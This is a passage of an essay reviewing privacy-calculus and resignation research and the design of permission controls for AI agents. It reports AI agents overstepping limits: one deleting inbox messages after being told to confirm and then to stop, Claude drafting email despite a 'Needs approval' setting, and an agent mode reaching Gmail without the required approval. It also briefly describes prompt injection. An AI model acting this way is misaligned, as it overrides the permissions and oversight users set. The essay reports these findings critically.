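Offers can also change how risky a request looks. *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus* (Li, Sarathy and Xu, 2010) studied purchases from an unfamiliar online seller and found that a reward could make people disclose *less* when the information seemed to have little to do with the purchase. Presumably, people wondered why the seller wanted the information so badly. The benefits and risks that people weigh are therefore not independent, and a company that offers a reward for seemingly irrelevant information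 may raise the user's estimate of the harm.

### An experiment with an agent that knows too much

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to an assistant speaking for its user than gift cards or monthly fees are. They divided 450 people in the United States into nine equal groups. Participants first supplied some ordinary facts about themselves and three things they would not want colleagues or relatives to know, such as an appointment with a therapist or a credit card debt. An agent then represented them in a text chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family holiday. The other two members of the chat were programs that largely followed a script.

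Depending on the group, the agent had everything the participant had written, only the facts they were happy to share, or nothing. The groups also differed in the agent's autonomy. In some, the participant had to approve every message. In others, the agent sent most messages by itself but stopped for approval when a second model detected sensitive information. In the rest, the participant could only watch.

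Participants then rated their privacy concern on a seven-point scale. The table, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates, shows how much concern differed from that of the group whose agent knew everything and needed approval for every message. Negative numbers mean less concern.

| What the agent knew | Approval for every message | Approval when it detected a risk | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
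| Everything, including secrets | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Only facts the user would share | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Nothing | −2.1 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

Whether the agent had access to the secrets generally mattered more than how often it asked for approval. Among people who approved every message, keeping the secrets from the agent reduced concern by 1.4 points, raised trust by 0.9 and raised willingness to use the agent by 1.1. When the agent had the secrets, asking only at risky moments reduced concern by 0.8 points and raised trust by 0.5 compared with asking every time, but had no significant effect on willingness to use it. Full autonomy made no significant difference to any of the three measures.

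Participants responded to risk much as the privacy calculus predicts, but the experiment involved little trade-off because their secrets did not help the agent. In the groups where the agent had access to everything, 81% of participants found it useful, compared with 89% where it had only what they were willing to share. An assistant that needs access to a medical appointment to plan around it would be a harder test, closer to the choice real users face.

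Zhang and colleagues stress that personal data had less effect on concern when the agent asked for approval at risky moments. The difference in concern between an agent with all the personal data and one with none shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2. They attribute this to a stronger feeling of control, and suggest that constant requests for approval tire people without making them feel in charge. But more than half of the narrowing came from people becoming more worried about the agent that had no personal data to reveal. Concern about that agent rose by about one point when it could send most messages without approval, while concern about the agent with all the data fell by 0.8 points.

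The most important result for the calculus is that many participants did not notice when their agent disclosed their secrets. Every agent with full access put at least one of the participant's own listed secrets into its messages, yet 37% of the people these agents represented said afterwards that the messages had contained nothing sensitive. A few may have seen the secret and thought it harmless in context, but they had listed it shortly before as something to keep from this very audience. Of the 65 people who did notice and could edit the messages, 58 removed at least one secret, so most people acted on the risk when they saw it.

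Slightly more people noticed when the agent asked only at risky moments (34 of 50) than when it asked every time (31 of 50). Zhang and colleagues treat this as an advantage of the design, but a difference of three people is weak evidence. The leaks also had no real consequences, since no real colleague or aunt saw them. Participants rated their willingness to use the agent on a scale, but didn't have to decide whether to connect a real account.

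### Could any choice count against the theory?

Critics object that the calculus, like Solove's argument about risk, can explain any choice after the fact. If a user connects their bank account, the benefits must have seemed greater than the risks, and if they refuse, the reverse. Discomfort at being watched can count as a cost that is certain to occur, and curiosity as a benefit.

The theory's defenders reply that it does make predictions when researchers measure beliefs separately from behaviour. People should share more when they expect more benefit and less when they see more risk. The review by Peng and colleagues mostly supports this. Perceived risks or privacy concerns were significantly related to disclosure in 95 of the 119 studies, published between 2018 and 2023, but not in the other 24.

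Peng and colleagues think poor matching between measures explains many of the failures, in line with the principle of compatibility. One study, for example, asked about costs arising from both companies' use of data and other people's reactions, but measured only what users disclosed to other people. Such mismatches occurred in 16 of the 24 studies without a significant result and in 25 of the 95 with one. The argument doesn't work for benefits, however. Of the 77 studies in which benefits predicted disclosure, 34 had mismatched measures and only 20 had matched ones. The reviewers suggest that benefits such as enjoyment may influence people through a quick feeling, while costs require deliberate thought. That may well be true, but it supports much of the critics' case, since a person who feels the benefit but has to reason about the cost is not really weighing one against the other.

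A count of significant results is also weak evidence of how strongly beliefs affect behaviour, because a weak relationship can be significant in a large sample and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Most of the studies (71) measured only people's intention or willingness to disclose, while 32 examined disclosure itself. An earlier review of such research, which Peng and colleagues cite, found that intentions explain only about 28% of the variation in behaviour.

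Another problem is that surveys usually ask about beliefs and sharing in the same sitting. People who have already decided they want an app may convince themselves that it is useful and safe, which would produce the predicted correlations even if they didn't weigh benefits against risks before deciding. Kezer and colleagues also point out that most analyses treat benefits and risks as two separate influences. The theory claims more specifically that people act on the difference between them, and a study can find both influences without testing that claim.

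Findings on trust show why it is hard to settle with surveys whether people share because they judge the trade worthwhile. In 19 of the 22 studies that included trust, people who trusted a service shared more. Defenders of this explanation count trust as part of the judgment because it lowers the perceived probability of harm. But people also rely on trust to avoid making that judgment. A user who connects an account because "it's Google" may never have thought about the probability of harm, and researchers can't easily use a questionnaire to distinguish this user from one who has.

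The critics also argue that people could not weigh the trade properly even if they tried. People lack information about what companies collect, and they tend to be optimistic about their own chances and to overestimate how much control they have. The Pittsburgh shoppers who had given up $2 for anonymity explained that they did not want anyone to track them or have their name. Only one mentioned anything like an actual danger, saying that the card "seemed to be safer". Many of the shoppers acted on a preference for privacy, but there is little sign that they had estimated any risks.

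Defenders of the calculus can answer that it concerns *perceived* benefits and risks, which need not be accurate. This reasonably supports using it to predict what people will do, but does much less to show that their consent is informed. A user can judge the trade worthwhile and be mistaken, for example by putting the chance of theft at 2% when it is 10%, or by approving a message without noticing that it contains their own secret. Agents make such mistakes more likely, because the user must estimate what a system will do with a whole inbox over many months. Only 11 of the 119 reviewed studies dealt with services that used AI, and all of them appeared before May 2023, when agents with standing access to people's accounts were not yet consumer products.

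Acquisti and colleagues, who ran the gift card experiment, suggest that people who feel they have little privacy value it less and become readier to sell their data, which leaves them feeling they have even less privacy. The rule has a similar effect because it counts only the *additional* harm from a grant. A user who believes that companies already have everything will put that harm close to zero, so almost any benefit is enough to justify saying yes. To an observer, this looks like a trade the user found worthwhile, although the user might describe it as giving up.

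## Do people share because they have given up on control?

Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) argued in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* that American marketers had mistaken resignation for approval. Marketers cited people's readiness to hand over data as proof that they liked what they got in return. Turow and colleagues thought that many people handed it over because they saw no point in refusing.

### The surveys behind the idea

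Turow and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,506 adult internet users by telephone in February and March 2015. Interviewers read out a series of opinions in random order. Of the respondents, 84% agreed with the statement "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", and 65% agreed that they had "come to accept" having little control over this. Turow and colleagues counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

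The interviewers also asked people whether they would let their usual supermarket collect information about all their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts. 43% said they would and 52% said they would not. Far fewer approved of such deals in general. When asked about three of them, 91% rejected the idea that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information without the customer knowing, 71% thought it unfair for a shop to monitor what they did online in return for free Wi-Fi, and 55% objected to a shop building up a picture of them to improve its service. Even on a generous reading of the answers, only 21% supported tradeoffs of this kind. Since twice as many would take the supermarket's offer, Turow and colleagues concluded that something other than approval explained why people would accept.

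The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the words "without my knowing" would put off many people who are happy to trade data openly. People can also think a deal is unfair but worth taking. A traveller who pays $6 for water at an airport may resent the price and still be better off with the water.

In 2022, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues asked 2,014 adults many of the same questions for *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023). This time 91% wanted control, 79% believed they had little, and 74% counted as resigned. The rise in resignation from 58% is not reliable evidence of a trend, because the first survey was by telephone and the second almost entirely online, and the wording changed from "come to accept" to "come to believe". Someone furious about their lack of control might agree with the new wording but not the old.

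Being "resigned" in these surveys mostly means holding two very common opinions at once, and neither opinion is about having stopped trying. If people's answers to the two statements were unrelated, about 55% would still have agreed with both in 2015 (84% of 65%), and about 72% in 2022. The actual figures are only two or three points higher. Another question in the 2022 survey comes closer to measuring whether people have stopped trying. In response, 46% said that trying to protect their data makes no difference, and 53% disagreed.

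### Who took the supermarket's offer?

Resigned people were about as likely as others to accept the supermarket deal in 2015. The published percentages imply that roughly 42% of resigned people took it, compared with 44% of everyone else. Supporters of tradeoffs were more likely to accept, at about 66% compared with 37% of everyone else. Turow and colleagues emphasized that 57% of the people who accepted were resigned and only 32% were supporters of tradeoffs, but 58% of the whole sample was resigned, as were about 59% of the people who did not accept.

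The researchers report that approving of tradeoffs had a correlation of 0.56 with accepting the various discounts, while resignation had a correlation of −0.01. They respond that resigned people are so numerous that a person who gives up data is more likely to be resigned than to support tradeoffs. That is true, but an attitude can be common among people who do something without being the reason they do it.

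The 2022 figures fit the resignation theory better. Of the people who took the deal, 81% were resigned, which implies that about 51% of resigned people accepted it, compared with about 34% of the rest. The theory predicts a difference like this, though this one comes from a single hypothetical question. The same survey found that about half of those who took the deal believed in tradeoffs. Since 81% and 50% total more than 100%, at least three in ten of them must have been both resigned and in favour of tradeoffs. A person can think a discount is a reasonable return for their data and also feel that they never had much chance of keeping that data to themselves.

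People who did better on a 13-question quiz about marketing were more likely to be resigned and more willing to trade their grocery data. Turow and colleagues took this to mean that the people best equipped to weigh benefits and drawbacks had concluded that the effort was futile. Many academics had explained careless sharing by ignorance, which would lead us to expect the most knowledgeable people to be the most careful. Ignorance was still common. In 2015, for example, 65% did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission.

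Americans did have little control in 2015 over what marketers learned about them, and people who do well in a quiz about marketing are likely to know this. Their agreement that they lack control may show knowledge more than despair. The survey also found that willingness to share rose more steeply with knowledge among people who were *not* resigned, which counts against the theory that resignation explains sharing. Informed people who still feel some control, and who share more than uninformed ones, seem to have considered the offer and found it fairly harmless. In 2022, about 74% of those who failed a harder quiz were resigned, compared with about 77% of those who passed, so the published figures show barely any link between knowledge and resignation.

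### How people come to feel this way

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe resignation as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine business practices encourage it. For example, companies often make the options for limiting data collection confusing and inconvenient on purpose, which discourages people who struggle with them, according to Route Fifty's *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025), which draws on Draper and Turow's work.

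Privacy settings that do work can have a similar effect. In the Policy & Internet interview *We aren't "rational actors" when it comes to privacy*, Draper gives the example of a photo on a social network. The person who posts it can choose who sees it, but has little say over what happens to its attached data or the record of who liked it. Draper calls this an "illusion of control". It also shifts the blame to users, since a person whose photo ends up in the wrong place appears to have mismanaged their settings. Draper worries that people who see such practices as inevitable will not organise against them, but leaves open whether companies intend this.

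It is hard to show that these practices *cause* resignation, because nearly everyone online has encountered them, which leaves no comparison group. The next best approach is to follow the same people for a long time. For *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and again in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 25 who completed all four interviews, 20 followed much the same course.

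At first the participants assumed that apps requesting their contacts or location needed them to work. Later, adverts and recommended videos began to echo their searches, and they realised they were being tracked. Around two thirds became more active in changing their settings. Some deleted their search history or opened second accounts, and one kept reinstalling Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, to try to erase what it had learned about them. Several were dismayed at how much they had given away through their early permissions.

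By 2023 most participants had largely stopped taking privacy precautions. Conversational AI had arrived, and they felt that a system could work out who they were from scraps of information. One participant had started typing sensitive questions to an AI instead of speaking them, but soon gave this up because "one less voice message really makes no difference". Another had avoided asking too many things in the same chat window but came to see this as self-deception, while admitting they had no clear evidence either way.

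These interviews are better evidence than a single survey that people can become resigned because their attempts to protect themselves don't seem to help. They don't show whether the precautions actually failed, since nobody checked what the systems had recorded. In China, a few very large apps combine messaging, payment, transport and identity checks, so leaving one is a serious step. Meng and colleagues think this made their participants feel more powerless than people might elsewhere.

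### Resignation, cynicism and apathy

Researchers in Europe have mostly studied a related attitude, privacy cynicism. In *Privacy Cynicism*, Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) define it as uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust about how online services handle personal data, which together make protecting oneself seem futile. They developed the idea from twelve focus groups in Berlin and Frankfurt and from online discussions, with about 190 people in all. Resignation in the American surveys is about control, whereas cynicism includes a low opinion of the companies' motives. Hoffmann and colleagues also see cynicism as a way of coping. People who want to use a service but fear what it does with their data can feel less torn if they decide that nothing they do would help.

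Apathy ordinarily means not caring. In the 2022 American survey, 18% agreed that they didn't care what companies learn about them online. But some researchers use "privacy apathy" for the belief that little can be done, which is much closer to resignation. In *Privacy cynicism*, Lutz and Hoffmann treat cynicism and apathy as related but separate ideas. Offering people an easy and effective way to keep their data private would be one way to tell the attitudes apart. A resigned person should be glad to use it, a cynic would suspect that it did nothing, and an apathetic person wouldn't bother.

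People don't always fit these categories. One participant in China, who found clients through online platforms and needed to be visible there, told the interviewers in every round that privacy was unimportant. This looked like clear apathy, but the participant also said "I do not really have room to worry about privacy", and it is hard to know how much they would have cared about it in a different job.

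To measure cynicism, researchers ask people how far they agree with statements about each of its parts. Melleu, in *Exploring Online Users' Attitudes and Behaviors*, used statements like these with 170 people for a master's project:

| Part of cynicism | Statement, in short | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | Apps might use my information for other purposes | 84% | 5% |
| Uncertainty | I must be careful, but I am one of many and the risk is unavoidable | 72% | 10% |
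| Powerlessness | Protecting my information is beyond my control | 69% | 9% |
| Resignation | I spend no time on protection because it can't work | 20% | 54% |

The sample is small and unrepresentative, so its exact percentages aren't very reliable. But a 2017 survey of 1,008 people in Germany, by the researchers who proposed the idea of cynicism, showed a similar pattern. *Data Capitalism and the User* (Grant, 2021), a summary of that work, reports that powerlessness was the most common part of cynicism and resignation the least common.

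The American surveys found that most people were resigned and the European ones found that few were, but "resigned" means different things in the two sets of surveys. Turow and his co-authors measured something close to powerlessness combined with a wish for control. In research on cynicism, resignation means that a person has stopped making an effort. Many people seem to feel powerless about their data, but far fewer seem to have given up trying to control it.

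In the German survey, people with better internet skills were less cynical, although they trusted companies no more than others did, and people who had experienced a threat to their privacy tended to be more cynical. Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed that cynicism weakens the effect of worry on behaviour, so that a cynical person worries but does nothing. Across the whole German sample, however, people who worried more did more to protect themselves. Cynicism had evidently not removed this link for most people, though the link could still be weak among the most cynical.

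### Three objections

Most of this research is correlational. Surveys may find that people who feel powerless share more, but those people may have shared first and felt powerless afterwards. Some research takes other approaches. The Nordic Centre for Internet and Society's *Special theme in Big Data & Society on Digital Resignation* lists a study by Yuner Zhu of what happened when the Chinese social network Weibo required users to disclose their location. Because users did not choose this change, studying it can help to show whether surveillance makes people cynical, but not whether cynicism makes them consent, since they had no option to refuse.

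Critics also point out that supposedly resigned people still take precautions. Three of the 20 participants in China who had reached the last stage still avoided uploading certain things or kept some other small habit. In the American survey, 73% of those who thought that protecting their data made a difference also said it would be naive to think they could do it reliably. Defenders reasonably reply that people can lock their front door without believing it would stop a determined burglar, and can keep a photo from their boss while having given up on keeping it from the company that stores it. Hoffmann and colleagues note that people respond more consistently to threats from those around them than to threats from institutions. The critics' objection does weaken the stronger claim that people who feel powerless will agree to anything.

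The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be out of place in a telephone poll, because it concerns honesty. 

Saying that one has no choice is an easy way to excuse a choice one likes. This partly fits the theory of cynicism, which holds that cynicism helps people justify using services they want. The excuse can also be true. But if powerlessness is partly an excuse, people should profess more of it when an offer is more tempting. Researchers could test this by making the same request with a large reward for some people and a small one for others. Another paper in the same collection, by Cho Hichang, examines how much feelings of helplessness come from a realistic assessment of the facts and how much from motivated reasoning.

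### What each explanation predicts

The privacy calculus and resignation should come apart when the circumstances change:

| Change | If people judge the trade worthwhile | If people have given up on control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone explains the risks | They share less if the risks are worse than they thought | They share about as much, since they think the data is lost anyway |
| Refusing becomes free and effective | Those who like the deal keep sharing | Most stop sharing |
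| Someone asks if they are content with the deal | Mostly yes | Mostly no |

The 2015 survey also tested whether explaining the risks changed people's answers. After offering the discounts, the interviewers named things the supermarket might infer from the groceries and asked whether the person would still accept. Acceptance fell from 43% to 33% if the shop would infer whether they bought low-fat food, to 21% if it would infer the family's state of health, and to 19% if it would infer their racial or ethnic background. The drop seems to be evidence that people do weigh benefits against drawbacks once they know the drawbacks, although Turow and colleagues count it against the idea that people make such trade-offs. It undermines the claim that the 43% who first accepted had understood the offer.

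The fall in acceptance is also hard for the resignation account to explain, because someone who thinks the supermarket will find out everything regardless has no reason to change their answer. The near-zero correlation between resignation and acceptance also covered these versions of the offer, so resigned people apparently backed out about as readily as everyone else. However, refusing a discount in a telephone interview costs nothing, while at a real checkout the same person would have to pay more for their groceries.

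In 2021 Apple came close to testing, on a very large scale, whether people refuse tracking when refusing is easy and doesn't lose them any features. Until then, an iPhone app could usually track people across other companies' apps and websites unless they found the right setting and turned tracking off. Since April of that year, apps have had to ask first, through a prompt with one button to allow tracking and another to refuse, and Apple doesn't let apps withhold features from people who refuse. Analytics firms published very different refusal rates, partly because they counted different groups of users, but they generally found that most people refused.

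The resignation account and the calculus can explain these refusals equally well. According to the resignation account, people had wanted control all along and took it once it was easy to get. The calculus explains the refusals by the effort involved. Suppose a user puts the harm from tracking at 50 cents a year and the value of more relevant adverts at 10 cents, so they would be 40 cents better off without tracking. They will leave the setting alone if finding it takes a dollar's worth of time, but they will refuse tracking if that takes one tap. Their opinion of tracking is the same in both cases, and the explanation doesn't require them to have felt helpless.

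The refusals are evidence against the marketers' claim that people had allowed tracking because they liked what they got in return. They also make widespread apathy less likely, although someone who doesn't care may tap "no" to get rid of a prompt. To tell hopelessness from a dislike of searching through menus, researchers would have needed to ask people beforehand whether they thought they could stop the tracking. A refusal also doesn't show that the person understood the question. Turow and colleagues include Apple's prompt among the forms of consent based on the mistaken assumption that people can follow what companies do with their data.

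The resignation account does best on whether people are content with the terms of sharing their data. In both surveys, most Americans rejected the tradeoffs put to them, and in 2015, 40% of those who would take the supermarket's discounts did not think it acceptable for a shop to use its information to build a picture of them. Defenders of the calculus can reply, like the traveller at the airport, that a deal may be worth taking and still be a bad one. They are right, but this reply keeps the calculus as an explanation of behaviour while giving up the suggestion that people who share their data are satisfied with the terms.

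### What is known about users of AI

No study seems to have tested resignation among people who use AI agents. Several from 2025 and 2026 come near it, mostly with chatbots.

Chatbot users often doubt that their conversations are private. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), most of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, worried about privacy and tended to disagree that their chats would stay private. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 121 participants (34.2%) doubted that a chatbot's privacy controls would work as promised. One feared that the company might use their information even if they opted out. Forty of the doubters also said the controls would make them want to disclose more honestly. These forty seem more cynical than apathetic, since they wanted the protection but didn't trust it.

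For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions such as Replika. Many felt uncertain or powerless about what the companies did with their data, but they still chose what to tell their companions. One user shared secrets about relationships and sex but kept back the deepest ones. The German survey similarly found that many people felt powerless but few had given up.

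Other results suggest that people share for reasons other than resignation. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of 846 adults in China, many of whom disclosed personal information in health consultations with a chatbot despite being very concerned about privacy. They did so because it was convenient and because they believed, sometimes mistakenly, that the chatbot would keep the information confidential.

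Research on AI agents has asked different questions. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) is a randomised survey of what people would let an AI agent disclose, and it also measured their need for privacy and their attitudes to AI. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents that edit files and run commands. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope and on whether it suited the task, which suggests that they were weighing their choices. But they were professionals who could inspect much of the agent's work, and the researchers did not set out to study resignation. Most people in Zhang and colleagues' group-chat experiment had not given up, since they usually removed secrets that they noticed and could edit out.

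### Telling the two apart for agents

Advertisers can mostly track people unless they object, so giving up is enough to explain why tracking continues. But an AI agent can't read an inbox until someone connects it, and feeling helpless isn't enough reason to do that. Resignation could still remove a reason to refuse, by making the added harm seem close to zero. The person would then connect the inbox because they expect the agent to help, so resignation and expected help would both explain the choice.

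When an assistant is very useful, it is hard to tell from outside whether people share their data because they have given up on control. iPhone users lost almost nothing by refusing to let an app track them, so their refusals were some evidence of what they wanted. People who refuse to connect an inbox may have to do hours of work themselves, so they might connect it whether they dislike the terms or are happy with them. If most people accept, as they may well do for a useful agent, we will learn very little from that about why.

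Researchers could learn more from requests that offer only a small benefit. They could have an agent ask for access to a person's contacts and randomly vary how much the access would help. If people weigh the help against their privacy, many should refuse when the help is trivial and accept when it is substantial. If they believe the company already has their contacts, most should accept even when the help is trivial. People who don't care about privacy would also accept, so the researchers would need to offer an equally helpful version that doesn't require access and see who chooses it.

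The researchers could also test the belief directly by telling some participants, truthfully, that the agent's maker has none of their mail and will receive none unless they connect the account. If these participants connect it less often than people who were not told, people must have been saying yes partly because they assumed their data was already gone. A month later, the researchers could ask both groups whether they were content with the arrangement and let them disconnect with one tap.

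The results would also depend on how easily people can do without an agent. The phone users in China felt trapped partly because so much of daily life ran through a few apps. An employee whose firm has switched on an agent for everyone might answer differently from someone who installed the same product at home.

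## Do permission prompts give users control over AI agents?

Both explanations assume that people notice what they are being asked to allow. Someone weighing a trade must know its terms, and someone who has given up must at least know there was something to refuse. Studies of phone permissions suggest that many people click "yes" without noticing what they are allowing.

### What phone permissions taught

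In 2011, the last page before installing an Android app listed what the app would be able to do, such as send text messages or read the user's contacts. The list drew on a set of 134 permissions. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that permissions existed. The survey showed respondents three permission warnings and asked what each permission would allow an app to do. Only 3% answered all three questions correctly.

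The quiz was demanding enough that someone could fail it and still understand the main risk. For instance, respondents had to know that permission to read calendar events does not include permission to edit them. In the laboratory, 24% of participants showed a competent though imperfect understanding. More than half of the survey respondents said they had turned down an app at least once because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 laboratory participants could give details of such a case.

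Felt and colleagues thought the careful minority might protect everyone else by warning them in app reviews. That works for a phone app because it asks all its users for the same permissions and mostly does the same things with them. Reviews work less well for an agent, because what it does with access to an inbox depends on what is in the inbox and what the user has asked for. One person's good experience is therefore weak evidence that another person's will be good.

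Phone makers later moved many permission requests to the moment when an app first needs the data. A request for the microphone makes more sense to someone who has just pressed a record button. Agents use the same approach, but they need permission far more often than a voice recording app does.

### When requests become routine

Consent fatigue is a decline in people's attention to permission requests as the number of requests grows. It differs from resignation, because a tired user may believe that refusing would work and still not read the request. It also differs from the inattention of many of the Android users, who had never paid attention to the requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts ignored warnings or granted too much access. One of those studies, by Anthony Vance and colleagues, examined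 how everyday notifications and security warnings become hard to tell apart. If that happens with agents, a stream of harmless requests could make users less likely to read an important one.

Furze reports in *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)* that programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether they are rubber-stamping, because they may want most of what the agent asks to do. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are for something the user would not want. A perfectly careful user would refuse those 20 and approve 98%. A user who refused 30 requests at random would approve 97%, but would on average catch fewer than one of the 20.

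A more useful measure is how often people approve the *bad* requests. Furze reports that Anthropic found people much more likely to approve risky operations than Claude Code was when it reviewed its own actions. Anthropic then made automatic review the default. The company also benefits if its agent stops less often, but the finding seriously challenges the view that a human decision is always safer.

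### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

Permission prompts are only one way for users to control an agent. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, most of them research proposals, that allow different permissions for different users. They divide how such a system works into three stages.

Some permission systems ask the user to state a policy, either by choosing from a short menu, such as "always", "once" or "never", or by writing it in plain language or structured rules. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), for example, lets a user write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". Five of the 21 systems instead infer a policy from the user's request and its context. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes another that predicts a user's choices from earlier ones.

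The system must then write a rule that a computer can apply. AC4A uses a language model to turn the sentence about July into a permission for particular calendar data, which the user can check and change. This step can go wrong without anyone noticing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated rules that banned one kind of action, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. But the model was often confident when it was wrong, so sending its uncertain answers to the user only reduced the 14% to 11%.

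At the last stage, the system enforces the rule. Ordinary program code can check each action against the rule, with the same result every time. A second language model can also check actions and handles unforeseen situations better, but its answers may vary. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In a few systems, the user enforces the rule by answering a permission prompt.

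An instruction typed to an agent may have no enforcement behind it, so the agent can ignore it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

Of the 21 proposals, twelve reduce the effort of stating a policy, eleven define policies with mathematical precision, and twelve enforce them with ordinary code or the user's own decisions, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. In *AC4A*, users can withdraw a permission, but another may cover the same data and leave the access in place, so users have to keep track of the overlap themselves.

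Nearly all these systems are meant to protect the user from an agent that makes mistakes or is manipulated by an attacker. Only one of the 21 treats the company that provides the agent as a possible threat. Someone mainly worried about what Meta or OpenAI will do with their mail would get little help from the other 20, however well the prompts worked.

### What five products offered in mid-2026

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the purpose, and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They set permissions where they could, assigned tasks, and then tried to withdraw the access. Muse and dots were not yet on sale, and the five products may have changed since.

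| Agent | How it handled permission | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | A choice of "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Make sure that "Needs approval" always led to a request |
| Claude Cowork | Requests for access to folders and for actions such as deleting files | Withdraw access from an old session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A request before every action that a permission covered | Approve actions in advance |
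| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or refuse individual actions |
| Codex | Requests by default, with automatic review as an option | Use automatic review for some tools only |

The products tended either to prompt the user often or to let a language model decide, with little explanation and little for the user to adjust. Michael and Roesner think the prompts create an appearance of control, because users who tire of them can only hand the decision to a reviewer whose workings they can't see. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came closest to avoiding this problem, because its automatic review was off by default and users could turn it on or off.

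The researchers set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. When asked, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. The harm was small, since the user had asked for an email and a draft stays in the user's account. But someone who chooses "Needs approval" has said they want to be asked, even if many people would gladly skip the prompt. Blocking the tool was the only certain way to prevent the behaviour.

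Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, properly asked users for permission to read or delete files in a folder, but they could not withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when the user reopened them. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end the access for good only by using the operating system's own controls, where these existed, or by uninstalling the app.

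ChatGPT's agent mode could open Gmail in its remote browser without the approval that ChatGPT required for the same account in chat mode. Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found similar gaps in a survey of how 18 web agents obtain authorisation, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in April 2026. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, the permissions were too coarse, the options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive, and what users selected on the screen often differed from the broader authorisation that took effect. The last problem is the worst for consent, because even users who read every prompt would authorise more than they had agreed to.

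### Comparing designs with simulated users

Two old principles of computer security help explain why designers find this hard. The first is that a system should check every access to every object. The second, least privilege, is that a program should get only the access it needs for its task. Asking a person to approve every access would produce an impossible number of prompts, but without asking, the system may lack information about what the task needs.

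*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender might be a cousin or a fraudster, and perhaps only the user can tell. The researchers built a test system to vary how much say the user has in such decisions. They compared six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts.

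In the Janus simulations, user input substantially improved privacy and security, and help from a language model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design was best in every setting, and the results depended on whether the simulation allowed for users getting tired. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan, the simulations showed that such a rule might not fit a later case. Since no real people took part, Janus can show what happens to a design if its users stop paying attention, but not how soon they would.

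### A day with an assistant that does too much

In August 2026, Yan ran an experiment with a final sample of 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach.

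One group had to approve or refuse every action. A second group decided only on actions that a language model had flagged as doubtful beforehand. People in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The table gives the percentage of people who said yes when the assistant asked to do something outside its task:

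| Overreach | Approved every action themselves | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
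| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

When people were shown every action, they blocked about 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions. They were evidently reading the prompts, since they approved a phone call to the airport far more often than a public post about their travels. This result is much better than one would expect from the Android studies or the 97% figure. But the study paid participants $10 and took about 11 minutes, with only 18 prompts to answer, so it may have been too short for much fatigue to set in.

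People who wrote rules in advance blocked only about 40% of the overreach, the lowest share of the three groups. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later, and when the assistant did ask, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, only 15 did so under an "allow" rule, and people approved the other 133 themselves.

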